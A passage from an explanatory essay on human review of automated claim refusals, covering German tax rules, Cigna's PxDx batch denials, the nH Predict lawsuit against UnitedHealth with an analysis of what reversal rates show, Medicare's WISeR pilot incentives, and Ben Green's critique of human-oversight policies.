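Each route also takes staff time. If 5% of the agency's claimants filled in the space, their 5,000 files would occupy the entire small review team described earlier. Because officials must check every flag, an understaffed office can't let flags expire, so it has to hire people or raise the threshold.

German law does not treat refusals differently from other decisions. A machine may issue an assessment that costs the taxpayer money. Section 152 also allows the tax office to impose a late-filing penalty automatically where the law makes the penalty compulsory, but gives no such permission where the office has discretion. Automation is sensible for a fixed penalty, although a person might still notice that the filing date was wrong.

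Section 88(5) requires a "sufficient number" of random checks but gives no figure, so a tax office could claim to comply with a sample too small to reveal a rise in errors. The authorities must not publish details of the system if doing so could endanger the uniformity and legality of taxation. When the provision was still a draft, the trade union ver.di drew attention to the secrecy of the instructions and checking parameters. A tax office could keep the threshold secret and still publish the number of random checks and the share of flags that officials upheld, which would not help anyone cheat.

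### A doctor's signature in 1.2 seconds

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at the American health insurer Cigna. It checked whether Cigna accepted the test or procedure on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. If not, a company doctor signed the denial, often in a batch with others. According to internal records the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

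Doctors spent about 100 hours on about 300,000 claims over two months, or roughly 1.2 seconds per claim. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors working full time for the two months. Requiring a doctor for every refusal therefore takes little time only if the doctors don't read the files.

Cigna replied that PxDx speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures and doesn't deny anyone care because the review happens after treatment. A denial at that stage doesn't prevent treatment, but it can leave the patient with the bill. California's law now covers reviews after treatment too. It also applies to any "software tool", so an insurer there couldn't defend a similar system by arguing that matching codes isn't AI.

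The reported speed is strong evidence that the doctors didn't examine individual patients' records. It isn't evidence that the denials were wrong, since a well-written list could be right about most mismatches. To test the review, an insurer or agency could take 100 closed files, add a deliberately wrong recommendation to refuse to each, and slip them into its reviewers' queue. If the reviewers corrected none of them, the insurer or agency could be 95% confident that they catch fewer than 3% of such errors. The share of recommendations that reviewers accept doesn't show whether they catch errors, because it could be high either when the recommendations are excellent or when reviewers sign everything.

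### Does a 90% reversal rate mean a 90% error rate?

In November 2023, the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over nH Predict, a program that estimated how long an elderly patient would need nursing-home care after leaving hospital. The families alleged that UnitedHealth used these estimates to cut off payment. They put the program's error rate at 90%, on the grounds that more than nine in ten of the denials patients appealed were reversed. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025) mentions the suit as drawing attention to the misuse of AI in coverage decisions.

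UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need and doesn't make coverage decisions, which it said follow Medicare's criteria. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. He ruled only on whether the allegations would support a case if true. STAT, a medical news outlet, had reported in 2023 that managers expected staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the program predicted. If that is right, staff had almost no freedom to disagree with the program, whoever formally made the decision.

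The 90% figure describes only the people who appealed. Suppose an insurer denies 100,000 requests, 200 patients appeal, and 180 of them win. At least 180 denials were wrong and at least 20 were right, so the error rate for all denials is between 0.18% and 99.98%. The appeals alone can't narrow that range, because nobody has checked the other 99,800 denials.

The answer depends on how much likelier people are to appeal a wrong denial than a right one:

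| Chance of appealing a wrong denial, compared with a right one | Share of all denials that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Half as high | 95% |
| The same | 90% |
| 9 times as high | 50% |
| 81 times as high | 10% |

The first row is possible because the patients with the strongest cases may be too ill to appeal. Reversals can also overstate errors, since a patient may win with evidence that the insurer didn't have when it first decided.

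The 0.2% appeal rate in the example is realistic for plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace. Insurers denied more than 49 million claims under these plans in 2021, and customers appealed fewer than 0.2% of them, according to data from the health research organisation KFF cited in West Hawaii Today by Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote SB 1120. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of Medicare that the lawsuit concerns, KFF found that patients or doctors appealed about 10% of refused authorizations in 2022 and won, at least in part, 83% of those appeals. By the same reasoning, between 8% and 98% of refusals were wrong.

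A random sample of refusals can give a better estimate of how many were wrong. The US health department's inspector general (2022) had doctors and coverage experts examine a sample of authorization requests that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had refused in one week of 2019. About 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. That rate, if it still held in 2022, would fit KFF's 83% reversal rate on appeal as long as people were about 33 times as likely to appeal a wrong refusal as a right one. Neither figure is specific to nH Predict. A random sample of the denials in which the program played a part would be much better evidence than its reversal rate.

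### Paying the reviewer from the savings

Medicare's WISeR pilot (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began in six states in January 2026. Private contractors use AI and other tools to screen requests for certain treatments, including skin substitutes and some knee operations. They receive a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work. Medicare's administrators say that licensed clinicians make every decision that a request fails to meet the coverage rules.

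Critics of the pilot object to the incentive. Suppose the invented agency paid a contractor £100 for each £1,000 claim the contractor refused. If the contractor reviewed files properly, at £40 each, and refused only improper claims, it would open only files with at least a 40% chance of being improper. If it instead spent £1 per file on a quick signature and refused every claim, it would make £99 on each.

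A fine of £500 for each wrongful refusal could correct this. It would make unchecked refusals unprofitable below 80%, the point at which the agency itself would switch from paying to refusing, but only if every wrongful refusal were discovered. If one in 100 were, the fine would have to be £50,000. An independent audit of randomly chosen refusals would be more practical than relying on appeals, and would also show whether the clinicians were exercising any judgment.

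### What does reviewing every refusal leave unchecked?

Having a person properly check every refusal protects people whom the system would turn away by mistake. It also limits the damage from large-scale failures, because a reviewer may notice that hundreds of claimants share the same implausible error. But it misses the many other harms that don't involve a proposed refusal.

| What goes wrong | Does the rule put it before a person? |
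|---|---|
| The system proposes a wrongful refusal | Yes |
| The system pays too little | Only if the law treats a reduction as a refusal |
| A sound claim waits weeks for review | Yes, but after the harm has begun |
| The claimant gives up after a request for documents | Usually not |
| The reviewer wrongly refuses a sound claim | Not a second person, unless the claimant appeals |
| The system pays an improper claim | No |

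Underpayment may be the largest gap in a rule that covers only refusals. Suppose the invented agency's system misreads payslips in 3% of its roughly 90,000 automatic payments and underpays each of those claimants by £300. About 2,700 people would lose a total of £810,000, as much harm as some 200 wrongful refusals. The agency would record all these cases as approvals, so the rule would not apply to them.

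The agency could extend the rule to any award below the amount claimed. If there were 9,000 such awards and they included all the underpayments, reviewing them would cost £360,000 and perfect reviewers would recover the £810,000. If its team could review only 5,000 files, the agency would have to start with the reductions the system was least confident about. It would then be using the law to choose which type of case to review, and the score to order the cases within that type. The rule wouldn't work for benefits where claimants report their circumstances and the system works out the amount, because there is no claimed amount to compare with the award. For those, the agency could look for unexplained falls from one month to the next and audit some awards at random.

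### Can mandatory review make a bad system acceptable?

There are reasons besides error rates to require a person to decide. An official can ask questions, accept an explanation that the form had no box for, and use discretion that the law gives to people. Claimants can also hold an official responsible for the decision.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and government, makes the main argument against relying on such rules. He examined 41 policies that call for some form of human oversight. The evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies expect, such as spotting a program's errors. He argues that the policies therefore give a false sense of security, which helps governments adopt flawed systems and lets agencies and suppliers shift the blame to front-line staff.

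Michigan's fraud findings fit the first objection, since many were wrong even when a person had some involvement. The second is harder to measure, but an agency that answers every criticism by saying that an official makes the final decision never has to show that its flags are worth acting on.

Removing the person could make decisions worse. In Michigan, the findings that the system made alone were wrong about twice as often as those that involved a person, although the cases may have differed. Benefits officials can also gather evidence the program lacks, unlike the participants in much of the research on oversight, but this helps only if agencies give them time to gather it.

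Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review that case and approve or reject it before the system is used. He isn't arguing for leaving the machine in sole charge. His argument is persuasive against treating a reviewer's presence as proof of safety, but much weaker as a reason to let a machine refuse claims unreviewed. An agency could meet part of his demand by running the test with deliberately wrong recommendations before launch, using its own staff and the minutes per file it intends to allow.
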